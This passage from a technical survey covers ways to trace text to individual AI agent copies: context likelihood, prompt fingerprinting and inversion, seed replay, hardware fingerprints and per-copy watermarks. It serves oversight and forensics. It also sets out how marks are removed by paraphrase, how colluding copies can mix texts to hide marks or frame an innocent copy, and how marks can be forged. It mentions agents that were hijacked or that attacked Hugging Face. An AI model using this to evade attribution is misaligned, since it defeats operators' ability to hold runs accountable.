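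*p*(*y* | *W*, *c*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *W*, *c*) × *p*(*y* | *W*, *c*, *r*).

Nobody can compute this sum exactly. The investigator can have the model write a few hundred samples of reasoning and average over them, but the result may be unreliable if the copy's actual reasoning was unusual.

To identify a message's author, an investigator has to score the message in each copy's context as it stood just before the message was written, which she can do only if she knows the times accurately enough. A copy that read the message later has the whole text in its context, and the model may then give the text a very high probability as a quotation. On the agents' message board, hundreds of runs had read some of the messages, so scoring a message in their complete contexts could have picked a reader instead of the author.

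A text may still be matched to its context after small edits. If an employee corrects a few words, those words may become improbable in every context, but the rest of the text can still be more probable in the right context than in the others. A translation or complete rewrite would remove most of the evidence.

The context that produced the text may also be missing from the candidates. A sensible precaution is to add a candidate containing only the company's standing instructions, and to accept the best match only if it fits the text much better than this one does. This guards against a false match when any copy could have written the text, but not when the text came from a missing run that dealt with the same customer.

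Rejecting a match whenever the text is improbable even in the best context works poorly, because some texts are less predictable than others. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers has a much higher probability than a list of random numbers, even if the model produced both correctly. They also show that someone who serves an altered model can adjust its temperature until its average probability looks normal.

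### Which instructions is a service using?

Outsiders rarely have the contexts, but they can sometimes test whether a service uses instructions they already know. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted to help companies detect stolen system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into a product. They ask the original service and the suspect service the same questions and collect three answers to each question from both. They then convert every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, average each service's three lists, and measure how close the suspect's average is to the original's.

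Correct answers to a factual question look alike, whatever instructions produced them, so the method also collects answers under an unrelated prompt from the same field. It then subtracts their similarity to the original from the suspect's similarity to the original.

The researchers used four models and eight kinds of task, including medical questions, maths problems and summaries. When the original and the clone ran on the same model, the average AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they ran on different models, it fell to 0.725.

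The prompt explained 42.9% of the variation in answers to maths problems, where different instructions lead to different ways of setting out the steps, but only 1.7% on a broad knowledge test, where most questions have one standard answer. Choosing questions whose answers differed greatly between the two prompts raised the AUC on the knowledge test from 0.878 to 0.980.

Chen and colleagues say that a majority vote over 25 questions detects a clone more than 99.9% of the time. That figure assumes that the questions are independent and that each one favours the clone 78.6% of the time. In 11 of their 128 combinations of models and tasks, the method did no better than chance, and asking more questions would not have helped. They attribute five of these failures to a data-loading error. The 99.9% figure also covers only real clones, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag a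 service that isn't a clone.

Small changes in style can also make it fail. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers, but made almost no difference on the knowledge test.

The result shows that instructions can leave a detectable trace in text even when the weights are the same. But the method would identify only the support product, not the individual copy, because all the product's copies have the same prompt. It also requires the suspected copy to answer new questions, so it can't be used on a single e-mail from a run that has ended.

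### Recovering a prompt from its outputs

Some researchers have tried to reconstruct prompts they had never seen. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a model's next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text, and it describes training a second model to reconstruct the prompt from them. Its method is now mainly of historical interest, because later methods use more of the output or need less access to the model.

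In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) used the probabilities from several steps of an answer instead of one. They compressed the probabilities without losing information, so their model could take in many more of them. They report strong results even for hidden system prompts, which are harder to recover.

A customer with a suspicious e-mail has only the text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) works from text alone, recovering a user's prompt from one answer and a system prompt from several. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text, so it predicts the previous token instead of the next one. Given an answer, the model can continue backwards to a prompt that might have produced it.

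A user's prompt is much more useful for attribution than a system prompt. The system prompt identifies a product, but a user's prompt comes from one conversation, so even a partial reconstruction could lead the operator to the right run. These methods recover prompts, but an agent that has worked for six hours also has a long history of tool results and notes, and a short e-mail can't contain enough information to reconstruct that history in full. An operator with stored contexts has a much easier task, since it only has to choose among them.

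### Repeating the random draws

Copies with identical contexts may still differ in their random draws. A sampling program uses a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. An operator that stored each run's seed can repeat the draws and check which run's draws produce the text.

In one common method, the model gives each possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The program adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and chooses the token with the highest total:

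chosen token = the *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ.

The context and weights determine the scores, and the seed determines the random numbers, so the operator can calculate which choices each seed produces.

This only works if the seeds differ. Programmers often use 42 as the seed, a habit that gave *LLM-42* (2026) its name. If a company starts all its copies with that seed, those with the same context will tend to write the same text, and the seed won't help to tell them apart.

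### Why the same request can give different text

Even with the right seed, a second run may not produce the same text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010.

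In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why this affects language models so often. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busy. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the same request can give slightly different scores at different times, even with the same weights, context and seed.

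The researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. At that setting the program always picks the most probable token, with no random sampling. They still got 80 different texts, though all 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Even the most common complete text appeared only 78 times, so an operator that regenerated it once and required an exact match would have failed 92% of the time.

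When the calculations added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the approach. In *LLM-42*, the server instead generates tokens quickly, checks them with a consistent calculation, and goes back if the results differ.

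Fixing the order of additions isn't always enough. *Vosti* (2026) emphasizes that the whole serving system has to behave consistently, including how it splits long prompts and reuses stored results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also matter. It found the problem especially serious in models that reason at length, because a tiny early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

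Recent systems report exact repetition under controlled conditions:

| Work | What matched | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| *CoRun* (2026) | 32 prompts on each of three models, run alone and in a batch of 32, with a fixed seed | At most eight tokens per answer |
| *EigenAI* (2026) | 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of processor | Small differences on another type |
| *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) | One major part of the calculation, on three types of processor | Not a test of complete texts |

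The first result is weaker than it looks, because the Feynman texts only began to differ at the 103rd token. The second is more convincing, but the developers were testing their own system. *EigenAI* also records the seed in a receipt for each output, which an operator could store with the run's identifier.

### Checking a text without an exact copy

Karvonen and colleagues avoid regenerating the whole text by feeding the original back into the model and checking, at each position, which token the seed would have produced after the preceding tokens. Each comparison starts from the original text, so one disagreement doesn't affect the later ones. Their method also measures how far the original token's total fell below the total of the token the seed would have produced. A tiny gap is probably a rounding difference, while a large one suggests the wrong seed or a different calculation.

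They designed this to check whether companies serve models correctly. One of their tests, however, closely resembles the problem of copies with identical contexts. They gave the same model the same prompts with two different seeds, then checked the texts from one seed against the other. The average probability of the tokens was almost the same for both seeds, as the theory predicts, so comparing likelihoods could not have separated them. Comparing the individual tokens could:

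| Model and setting | Agreement with the right seed | Agreement with a wrong seed | Tokens to separate 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% | About 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% | About 60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same hardware and software | Almost 100% | 85% | About 75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different serving software | 95% | 85% | About 230 |

A wrong seed still agrees most of the time because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the random numbers are. The last column is not an experimental result. It applies the formula ln(*N*/*e*)/*D* to the agreement rates, with a 1% risk of error and

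*D* = *m* ln(*m*/*u*) + (1 − *m*) ln((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)),

where *m* and *u* are the rates for the right and wrong seeds, as in record linkage. It assumes that agreements at different tokens are independent, and in a real message they may not be.

The experimental results fit these estimates fairly well. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method's AUC for telling the right seed from a wrong one was 0.87 with ten tokens, 0.98 with 30 and 0.9999 with 100. With 1,199 wrong seeds to exclude, an AUC of 0.9999 leaves up to a 12% chance that at least one fits better than the right seed, so 100 tokens would not quite be enough. Karvonen and colleagues drew their tokens at random from many texts. Tokens from a single message resemble one another more, so an investigator with only one message may need a longer sample.

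An operator that required every token to agree would reject the right run about half the time or more. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that in honest replays of four models, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens disagreed, but 41% to 87% of complete responses contained at least one disagreement.

Differences in context also seem to affect this kind of comparison. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, two that differed noticeably from the reference turned out to use an older system prompt and an older conversation format. The researchers think this explains much of the difference, but they didn't separate it from other possible causes, such as the type of processor. An investigator could reject the right run because she had stored its messages but not the exact format in which the model received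 them.

For an agent, the operator also has to replay what happened between messages. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the causes of agents' failures, records every outside input, such as a search result, and reuses the recorded version instead of repeating the search. It can't always reproduce the model's own output. The replay was exact with a local model that handled one request at a time and had a fixed seed, but not with models that companies host for many users, so the method reports how often the agent's actions match.

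## Can the hardware behind an instance be recognised?

Two computers of the same make and model, running the same software, can differ enough for a stranger to tell them apart over the internet. Factories can't make two chips exactly alike, so their clocks and the parts of their processors run at slightly different speeds. An investigator who found such a trace of the copy that sent a fraudulent e-mail might recognise the machine behind it, but she would still have to find out which of the machine's jobs was responsible. An agent also usually depends on at least two machines, one that runs the model and one that runs its tools.

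### Clocks that run fast or slow

Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, measured computers' clocks from a distance. Many internet connections use a protocol called TCP, in which each packet can include a timestamp from the sender's clock. The recipient compares these timestamps with an accurate clock. If the sender's clock has advanced by *w* seconds since the first packet and the recipient's by *t* seconds, then

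*w* − *t* ≈ *s* × *t*,

where *s* is the clock's skew, usually given in parts per million (ppm). A clock with a skew of 20 ppm gains about 1.7 seconds a day.

Packets take varying times to arrive, and a delay always makes the sender's clock look slower than it is. Kohno and colleagues therefore drew a line along the upper edge of the measurements instead of through the middle, and took its slope as the skew. Their estimates for one laptop differed by at most 0.67 ppm when it connected from homes, businesses and campuses on both coasts of North America.

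Kohno and colleagues also measured the clock skews of 69 apparently identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. The skews ranged from about −6 to 49 ppm, while the highest and lowest daily estimates for a single PC differed by 0.71 ppm on average. If the method can separate skews that are 1 ppm apart, that range has room for about 55 different values, so some of the 69 PCs must have shared one. The researchers could easily distinguish some of the PCs but not others.

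Kohno and colleagues estimated from a recording of internet traffic that a clock's skew gives an eavesdropper at least six bits of information. Six bits would narrow 1,200 machines down to about 19. They expected the method to be most useful for showing that a device was not involved in an incident. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* is more pessimistic than earlier work and warns that precise identification can be hard or even impossible.

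Clock skew could still help when a gateway puts many programs behind one address, as in the e-mail case. Some gateways change the addresses but not the timestamps, so a recipient could use the skews to estimate how many machines are behind the gateway. Others end the agent's connection and open their own, so the recipient measures the gateway's clock instead.

### Differences between identical graphics processors

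A graphics processor has many execution units that work in parallel. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page can compare their speeds. The page has the processor draw several points at once. It gives one point a long calculation and the others almost none, so the unit with the long calculation determines how long the drawing takes. The page repeats this with different points, and the list of drawing times is the processor's fingerprint.

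The researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups. The devices in each group had the same or closely related hardware, and two existing fingerprinting services could tell few or none of the PCs in a group apart. A classifier trained on the drawing times did much better than guessing:

| Devices | Number | Guessing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with Intel HD 2500 graphics | 10 | 10% | 93% |
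| PCs with Intel HD 4600 graphics | 23 | 4% | 64% |
| PCs with Intel UHD 630 graphics | 15 | 7% | 56% |
| PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics | 10 | 10% | 96% |
| Apple Mac minis | 4 | 25% | 73% |
| Samsung phones, four groups | 6 to 8 each | 13–17% | 37–93% |

To check that the classifier was recognising the processor, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two PCs. The classifier still identified both PCs correctly. When they instead swapped the processors, which on these PCs included the graphics units, the classifier identified each PC as the one its processor had come from.

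The test conditions were favourable, with idle machines and hundreds of training examples from each. In one group of PCs, accuracy was only 50% after a restart. When a classifier trained on one version of Chrome was tested on the next major version, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 60%, although training on both versions restored it.

Laor and colleagues also collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. The method recognised the right device 5.4% of the time after one earlier visit from each device and 9.2% of the time after ten, compared with 0.05% for guessing. The method is too inaccurate to identify a device on its own, but combining it with an ordinary browser fingerprint raised the median time a site could track a weekly visitor from 17.5 to 28 days.

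Changes to browsers can defeat this kind of fingerprint. Laor and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier method that timed the main processor and got no useful data, probably because Chrome had since made its timer less precise. The privacy-focused Tor Browser blocks a function that DrawnApart needs.

Two of the same researchers, Laor and Oren, describe a newer method in *Poster: LockedApart* (2025). It makes the parts of the graphics processor race for access to shared memory and records the order in which they succeed. This needs no timer, so a less precise one would not stop it. On six identical PCs, LockedApart was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and, in Chrome, 1.5 times as accurate. But in the poster's chart, the accuracy of both methods is about 60% or below, whereas DrawnApart had scored between 70% and 96% in 2022 on ten PCs with the same graphics card. *CPU-Auth* (2026) returns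 to the main processor and fingerprints how it adjusts its voltage and speed.

### What a model's answers reveal

A language model's answers may reveal what type of processor computed them, even though someone sending prompts can't run their own program on that processor, the way a web page can on a visitor's. This may be possible because rounding varies with the type of processor and the serving program. The same rounding differences make it hard to replay a run exactly.

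Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used this effect to tell types of graphics processor apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Their method needed the model's token probabilities, which most chat services don't show. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, needed only the model's text output. They asked questions that the model was almost equally likely to answer either way.

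A classifier can recognise the system a model is running on from its answers to many questions, because the same model can answer differently on different systems. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, a small Qwen model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on a system with an Nvidia A100 processor, 50% on one with the newer H100, and 56% on another H100 system with different serving software. At a temperature of zero, the first system therefore answers "No" and the last answers "Yes".

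Wimbauer and colleagues built 30 systems from three types of processor, four serving programs and six versions of the code for one major part of the calculation. At a temperature of zero, they identified every component correctly, using only 113 prompts in the best case. Each system gave the same answers every time, so the classifier only had to match them to answers it had already seen. When the servers handled larger batches of requests than any in the training data, accuracy in identifying the processor type was 97% with one model but 68% with another.

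Random sampling made the task harder. With 50 answers to each prompt, the classifier identified the right processor type 78% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% for guessing. If the temperature differed from the one used in training, accuracy fell to between 34% and 42%. The method also requires a copy of each possible system for training, so Wimbauer and colleagues accept that it may not work on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

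Both studies identify a type of processor, but neither tests whether two H100s can be told apart. Text probably can't distinguish them, because the design of the chip and the software determine the order of the additions. Two working H100s with the same software and the same batch of requests should therefore produce the same numbers, and the exact matches in the EigenAI test support this. DrawnApart relies on differences in speed between the parts of a processor, which don't change the result of a calculation. An outsider could time a model's answers, but network delays and other customers' requests would probably hide such small differences.

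Knowing the processor type could help to tell copies apart if the operator uses several types. If a tenth of the copies run on A100s, learning that the source is one of them gives 3.3 bits of information. But to identify the processor, an investigator has to send the suspected system a long series of new prompts, so the method can't be applied to a single e-mail. The operator can make this testing unnecessary by recording the server's name with each request.

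### From a server to an instance

Even knowing exactly which server is in use leaves many candidate instances, because servers handle many conversations at once and a conversation can move between them. Wimbauer and colleagues tested batches of up to 256 requests.

Suppose a company's 1,200 copies use ten model servers. Each copy sends one request a minute, each request takes ten seconds, and a scheduler assigns it to a server at random. At any moment 200 requests are in progress, 20 on each server. The investigator learns that server 7 computed the fraudulent message. How far this narrows the search depends on how precisely she knows the time:

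| What she knows | Copies that remain |
|---|---|
| Server 7, at an exact moment | 20 |
| Server 7, within a given minute | About 140 |
| Server 7, within a given hour | About 1,198 |

The last row follows from each copy making 60 requests in an hour. The chance that none of them goes to server 7 is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every copy has used the server. Even if the investigator knows the exact moment, they need another 4.3 bits of information to narrow 20 copies down to one.

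Knowing the server doesn't help link two messages under this arrangement, because two requests go to the same server a tenth of the time whether they come from the same copy or different ones. An operator might instead have the scheduler always return a copy to the server it used before, to reuse stored calculations. Knowing the server would then narrow the candidates to 120 copies even if the time was unknown, and two messages from different servers would almost certainly come from different copies.

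These figures include only the company's own copies. If the company rents the model from a provider that mixes many customers' requests, an outsider who identified the server would have far more conversations to consider. A large model may also be spread over several processors, so a fingerprint of one chip would identify only part of the hardware that produced the message.

### The container where the tools run

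The processor that runs the model usually has no direct contact with the websites an agent visits. The harness opens pages and runs programs for the model, often in a container on another machine. A website that measured clock skew or drawing times would be measuring that machine or a gateway in front of it, not the model server.

Containers on one machine share its clock and processor, so these clues still may not identify a run. When Kohno and colleagues simulated 200 computers on a single real computer, the clocks drifted together, which showed that they all ran on one machine but gave no way to tell them apart. The clocks of five virtual machines on one computer instead had skews of more than 400 ppm that changed over time. A changing skew would make a poor fingerprint, though it might reveal that a machine was virtual.

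A container's address and files are better clues, because they often belong to only one run. The investigator can use the operator's log of containers to match the address to the run, as in the e-mail case. An attachment to the fraudulent e-mail might also contain a temporary file name or a creation time that matches a file in only one container. The investigator can look for these without knowing which server ran the model.

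A clock can also show when a machine started. On most of the systems that Kohno and colleagues studied, the TCP timestamp began at zero after a restart, so it showed how long the computer had been running. They used this to match computers in two recordings of internet traffic made eight days apart, after disguising the addresses in one of them. Their program paired computers that matched on two technical settings and whose running times differed by eight days, give or take five minutes. Of the 4,613 pairs, 58% were correct.

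If an operator gives each of 1,200 runs its own virtual machine and starts them evenly over a day, one starts every 72 seconds, so a running time accurate to a few seconds would usually identify the run. Running time would be a much weaker clue if the operator started them all in one batch. Ordinary containers share the running time of the machine they are on, so the investigator would instead need each container's start time, which should be in the operator's log. Current versions of Linux add a random amount to the timestamps of each connection, which hides the running time from outsiders.

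All this depends on the operator keeping runs in separate containers. The two copies in container 12 in the e-mail case had the same address, clock and files. A helper may also work in its parent's container, and an agent can work through a machine that its operator doesn't control, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

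## Can each copy be given its own mark?

An operator can mark each copy's text on purpose, whereas most clues in a text arise by accident, from what a copy happened to read or which words it happened to draw. To add this watermark, the operator makes the software that picks the words work slightly differently for each copy. A reader won't notice the watermark in a message, but a program with the right secret key can measure it. It can separate copies with the same weights and context, and it remains when someone pastes the text into another document and loses the records.

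### How a text watermark works

At many points in a text, several next tokens would do equally well. In one common method, the sampling program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and seeds a random number generator with the result. The generator labels each token in the vocabulary green or red, with equal chances. The program then multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, where δ sets the strength of the mark, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

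Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "soon" or "shortly". If only "soon" is green and δ is 2, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. The labels change after every token, so the copy doesn't favour "soon" in general.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It works out the labels again and counts the green tokens. In a text without the mark, about half the tokens are green. If a text of *n* tokens contains *g* green ones, the excess in standard deviations is

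*z* = (2*g* − *n*) / √*n*.

In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, chance produces 117 or more green tokens about 1% of the time.

Only someone who controls the sampling program can add this kind of watermark, so a company that rents its model usually has to ask the provider to do it. The watermark key, like a signing key, stays outside the model's context.

### A key for each copy

The simplest way to distinguish 1,200 copies is to give each its own key and test a suspicious text with all of them. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 12 keys would seem to match any text, including one that a person wrote. To keep the total rate at 1%, the operator has to divide it among the keys:

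0.01 / 1,200 ≈ 0.000008,

or about 8 in a million for each key. A text of 200 tokens then needs 131 green tokens instead of 117. With a million keys it would need about 140.

If the mark makes 65% of a copy's tokens green, a 200-token text reaches the threshold for 1,200 keys slightly less than half the time, and a 400-token text reaches it about 96% of the time.

These figures depend on the detector's false-alarm rate matching the formula's prediction. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran detectors on 1,000 passages of human writing and found that two published methods raised more false alarms than they should have. A thousand tests are too few to confirm a rate of 8 in a million, but an operator can run more by creating extra, unused keys. Testing 10,000 of these keys on 1,000 unmarked texts makes ten million tests, which should produce about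 80 false alarms if the prediction is right.

An operator that forks or restores a run should give each continuation a new key, so that the branches carry different marks from then on.

### One key and many numbers

Testing every key is easy for 1,200 copies but slow for a large public service. ChatGPT, for example, reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, 2024). The alternative is to use the same secret key for all copies and embed a different number in each copy's text. Numbering 1,200 copies takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, and numbering a million takes 20.

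Cohen and colleagues create two keys for each binary digit of a copy's number, one for 0 and one for 1, and mark the text with the key that matches each digit. For 11 digits, the detector tests only 22 keys. Other methods use the preceding tokens to choose which digit the next token will represent, and swap the red and green lists if that digit is 1. Gloaguen and colleagues instead give each token in the vocabulary a separate label for every digit, and favour tokens whose labels match as many of the number's digits as possible. Their decoder recovers each digit by majority vote across the tokens.

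A basic decoder returns a number for any text, even an unmarked one. If 1,200 of the 2,048 possible numbers belong to copies, a random result will match a real copy 59% of the time. Adding six check bits, which the decoder can calculate from the other 11, reduces this to just under 1%. But all 17 bits must now be right. If each bit is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, that happens only 84% of the time. Papers that report the accuracy of single bits can therefore make a method look much better at naming copies than it is.

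### How much text the number needs

*ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the whole number is recovered correctly. Its method arranges the vocabulary in a secret order around a circle and favours tokens near a point that depends on the number and the key. The table also includes an 8-bit test by Gloaguen and colleagues and figures from *Look It Up* (2026) for an earlier method.

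| Method | Size of number | Length of text | Whole number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilani and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 16 bits | 50 tokens | 59.8% |
| The same | 16 bits | 100 tokens | 90.3% |
| The same | 16 bits | 300 tokens | 97.6% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 8 bits | 250–350 tokens | 97.0% |
| Earlier method in *Look It Up* | 16 bits | Short text | About 74% |
| The same | 24 bits | Short text | About 30% |

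At 100 tokens, or about 75 words, the method is accurate enough to be useful for 1,200 copies. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 numbers, so a random result would match one of the 1,200 copies less than 2% of the time. But accuracy depends on the model, and with Qwen3-8B the same method recovered 80.5% of the numbers at 100 tokens.

Gilani and colleagues also calculated the most information any method could embed without changing the model's average probabilities. In a simplified case, where the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens from a large vocabulary, the limit is about 0.28 bits per token. At that rate, even a perfect method would need about 40 tokens to embed 11 bits. The limit is below one bit because the decoder receives only the chosen token, not the alternative.

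Larger numbers can also take longer to decode. Gilani and colleagues compare the text with every possible number, so each extra bit doubles the number of comparisons. According to *Look It Up*, trying every 32-bit number took about 8 hours for one short text. Methods that decode each digit or block of digits separately are much faster, but *XMark* (2026) notes that one well-known method of this kind is accurate only when the text is long enough.

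### Finding each agent's part of a text

A report may contain passages by several agents, with nothing to show where one stopped and another began. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, gave each agent its own key to make it possible to find these boundaries. At every token, the key determines a secret order of the vocabulary and a pattern of small changes to the tokens' scores. An auditor with all the keys calculates how well each token fits each agent's pattern, averages the results over windows of 64 tokens, and looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes.

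All the agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they had the same weights but different contexts. The researchers tested groups of four, five and six agents that communicated in a chain, in a tree or through a central agent. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent, depending on the group.

The marks explain only part of this result. A method that ignored them and compared the wording with typical text from each agent got 73% to 77% of the tokens right. The agents could therefore be partly told apart by their writing alone, which may not be true of a thousand support agents that do the same job.

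Nian and colleagues also tried the method on failed runs from Who&When, a dataset for testing whether models can find the agent at fault. With the agents' names in the log, the best approach found the responsible agent 54% of the time. Without the names, accuracy fell to 4%, and identifying the agents by their marks raised it to 24%.

The method tolerated some editing:

| Change to the text | Loss in token accuracy |
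|---|---|
| Last quarter removed | 0.6% |
| Translation into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
| A tenth of the passages replaced with unmarked text | 5.6% |

In these tests, the researchers gave the detector the start and end points of each agent's passage. An auditor who had to find those points in an edited text would probably lose more accuracy.

Adding unused keys made little difference: with six agents, accuracy was 82.9% when the auditor had six keys and 82.7% with 14. A company with 1,200 copies would have more trouble telling them apart. With the red and green method, the highest green-token count among three wrong keys is typically about 35 in an unmarked window of 64 tokens, but among 1,199 wrong keys it is about 45. The right key's count has to be higher than that, so the company would need a stronger mark or longer passages.

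Quotations can mislead the auditor. If one copy repeats another's message word for word, the repeated message has the same tokens in the same order, so the detector will attribute it to the copy that first wrote it. On the message board in the Hugging Face attack, this would have helped investigators find where an idea began, but they could have wrongly concluded that the original author also made the repost.

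### Code, commands and actions

A watermark works only where more than one next token is plausible. Suppose the model is writing a program and gives the correct next token, which is red, a probability of 99%, and a green token the other 1%. Setting δ to 2 raises the chance of a wrong token from 1% to 7%, but it adds almost nothing to the mark because the copy still picks the red token 93% of the time. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes a way to limit such errors by weakening the mark wherever the model is confident.

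Short messages have the same problem because they contain few choices. A 30-token message needs at least 27 green tokens to identify one of 1,200 keys at the same false-alarm rate. The bank details in a fraudulent e-mail can't carry the mark, because the copy has to write them exactly. A command to delete a file may be only a few tokens long, all fixed by the file's name.

An operator can instead mark what an agent does. For example, if two search results look equally useful, the harness can use the run's key to choose which one the agent opens first. An innocent run's key matches each choice half the time, so it matches 17 choices in a row about once in 131,000. Among 1,199 innocent runs, the chance that any run's key matches all 17 is just under 1%. Rewriting the agent's messages doesn't affect this mark. But the investigator has to know which options the agent had at each point, and an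 agent with a narrow task may never face 17 choices that don't matter.

### Does the mark make the text worse?

A stronger mark is easier to detect but changes the model's choices more. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this trade-off using marks that encoded a 32-bit number. Without a mark, their model solved 46.3% of the problems in a programming test. Among settings that kept this score at 40% or more, the best method recovered the whole number 17.3% of the time.

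Some watermarks avoid the trade-off on average. Gilani and colleagues' method, for example, leaves the probability of each next token unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The guarantee is weaker for a copy that keeps one key over a long run, because it may make the same choice whenever the same few words come up. In the researchers' own programming test, Llama3-8B solved 74.8% of the problems within five attempts without the mark and 70.0% with it. The test had only 164 problems, so the difference could be due to chance, but a real loss of that size can't be ruled out.

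Ordinary users may also be uncomfortable if a provider can trace text to them. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023), which introduced an early method for embedding numbers, acknowledges this concern but argues that it matters only when a user publishes the text, often where people can identify her anyway. That does little to reassure someone who publishes anonymously. A mark for each run would reveal even more, because it could lead the provider to the conversation that produced the text.

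### Removing and forging marks

Even small edits remove a lot of the evidence, because each token's label depends on the tokens before it. If the labels depend on the previous three tokens and an editor replaces one token in ten at random, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the tokens keep their original label.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven methods of marking text with a 32-bit number, keeping the mark weak enough to preserve quality. After a tenth of the words were deleted or replaced, the best method got 71% of the bits right, compared with 50% for guessing, and every method recovered the whole number very rarely, if at all. After another model paraphrased the text, every method was close to guessing. Making the marks much stronger helped against word changes but hardly helped against paraphrase.

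Shorter numbers survive mild editing better. In Gilani and colleagues' tests, each sentence had a 30% chance of being translated into French and back. The method still recovered 90.4% of the 16-bit numbers from 300 tokens of Llama3-8B text, but only 50.7% from 100 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues accept that a determined, well-resourced attacker can remove a watermark, but argue that even a little extra work can make misuse significantly harder. In the e-mail case, an attacker who hijacks a support agent may not bother to rewrite its messages, and the customer has no reason to change the text before reporting it.

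Forgery is more dangerous than removal because it can lead investigators to blame the wrong copy. Someone who collects enough text from one copy may learn which words its key favours and imitate the pattern, and anyone who steals the key can reproduce the pattern exactly. Using a separate key for each run limits how much text a forger can learn from. The operator should also keep the keys secret, even though this stops outsiders from checking texts themselves. A watermark is therefore weaker proof of identity than a cryptographic signature, which outsiders can check without being able to forge it.

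### When copies combine their texts

Copies that work together can hide their marks by mixing their outputs. If two copies write alternate sentences, a detector using either copy's key finds only half the usual excess of green tokens in the combined text. Random variation in the share of green tokens shrinks only with the square root of the text's length, so the detector needs about four times as much text to pick out the smaller excess. With *c* copies it needs about *c*² times as much. If the copies contribute long passages, an auditor can look for each passage separately, as Nian and colleagues do.

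Embedded numbers can fail in a worse way, by identifying a copy that wrote none of the text. Suppose copies 3 and 5 have the binary numbers 0011 and 0101, which differ only in the middle two digits. A mixture of their texts may decode as 0111, the number of copy 7.

Publishers faced this problem long before language models. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a film distributor that sends each reviewer a copy with a different hidden code, one letter in each of several scenes. If one reviewer leaks her copy, the code identifies her. But several reviewers could combine scenes from their copies into a new version. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) explains that they could also compare their copies to locate parts of the codes.

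Boneh and Shaw introduced codes that resist this by using longer numbers, chosen so that a mixture will very probably still be traceable to at least one colluder and to no innocent party. Boneh and Shaw assume that colluders can't change a digit that is the same in all their copies. The length of the codes grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010).

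Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square. His method makes 1 common at some positions and rare at others, then draws each copy's digits at random with those frequencies. A copy scores more for sharing a rare digit with the leaked version than a common one, much as a rare detail counts for more in record linkage. Copies above a threshold count as guilty. For *n* copies, *c* colluders and a total chance ε of accusing an innocent copy, the original code has about

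100*c*² ln(*n*/ε)

digits. Tardos also proved that no code can improve on this by more than a constant factor. That factor turned out to matter, because Laarhoven and de Weger's codes need only about 4.93% of the original length when there are many colluders.

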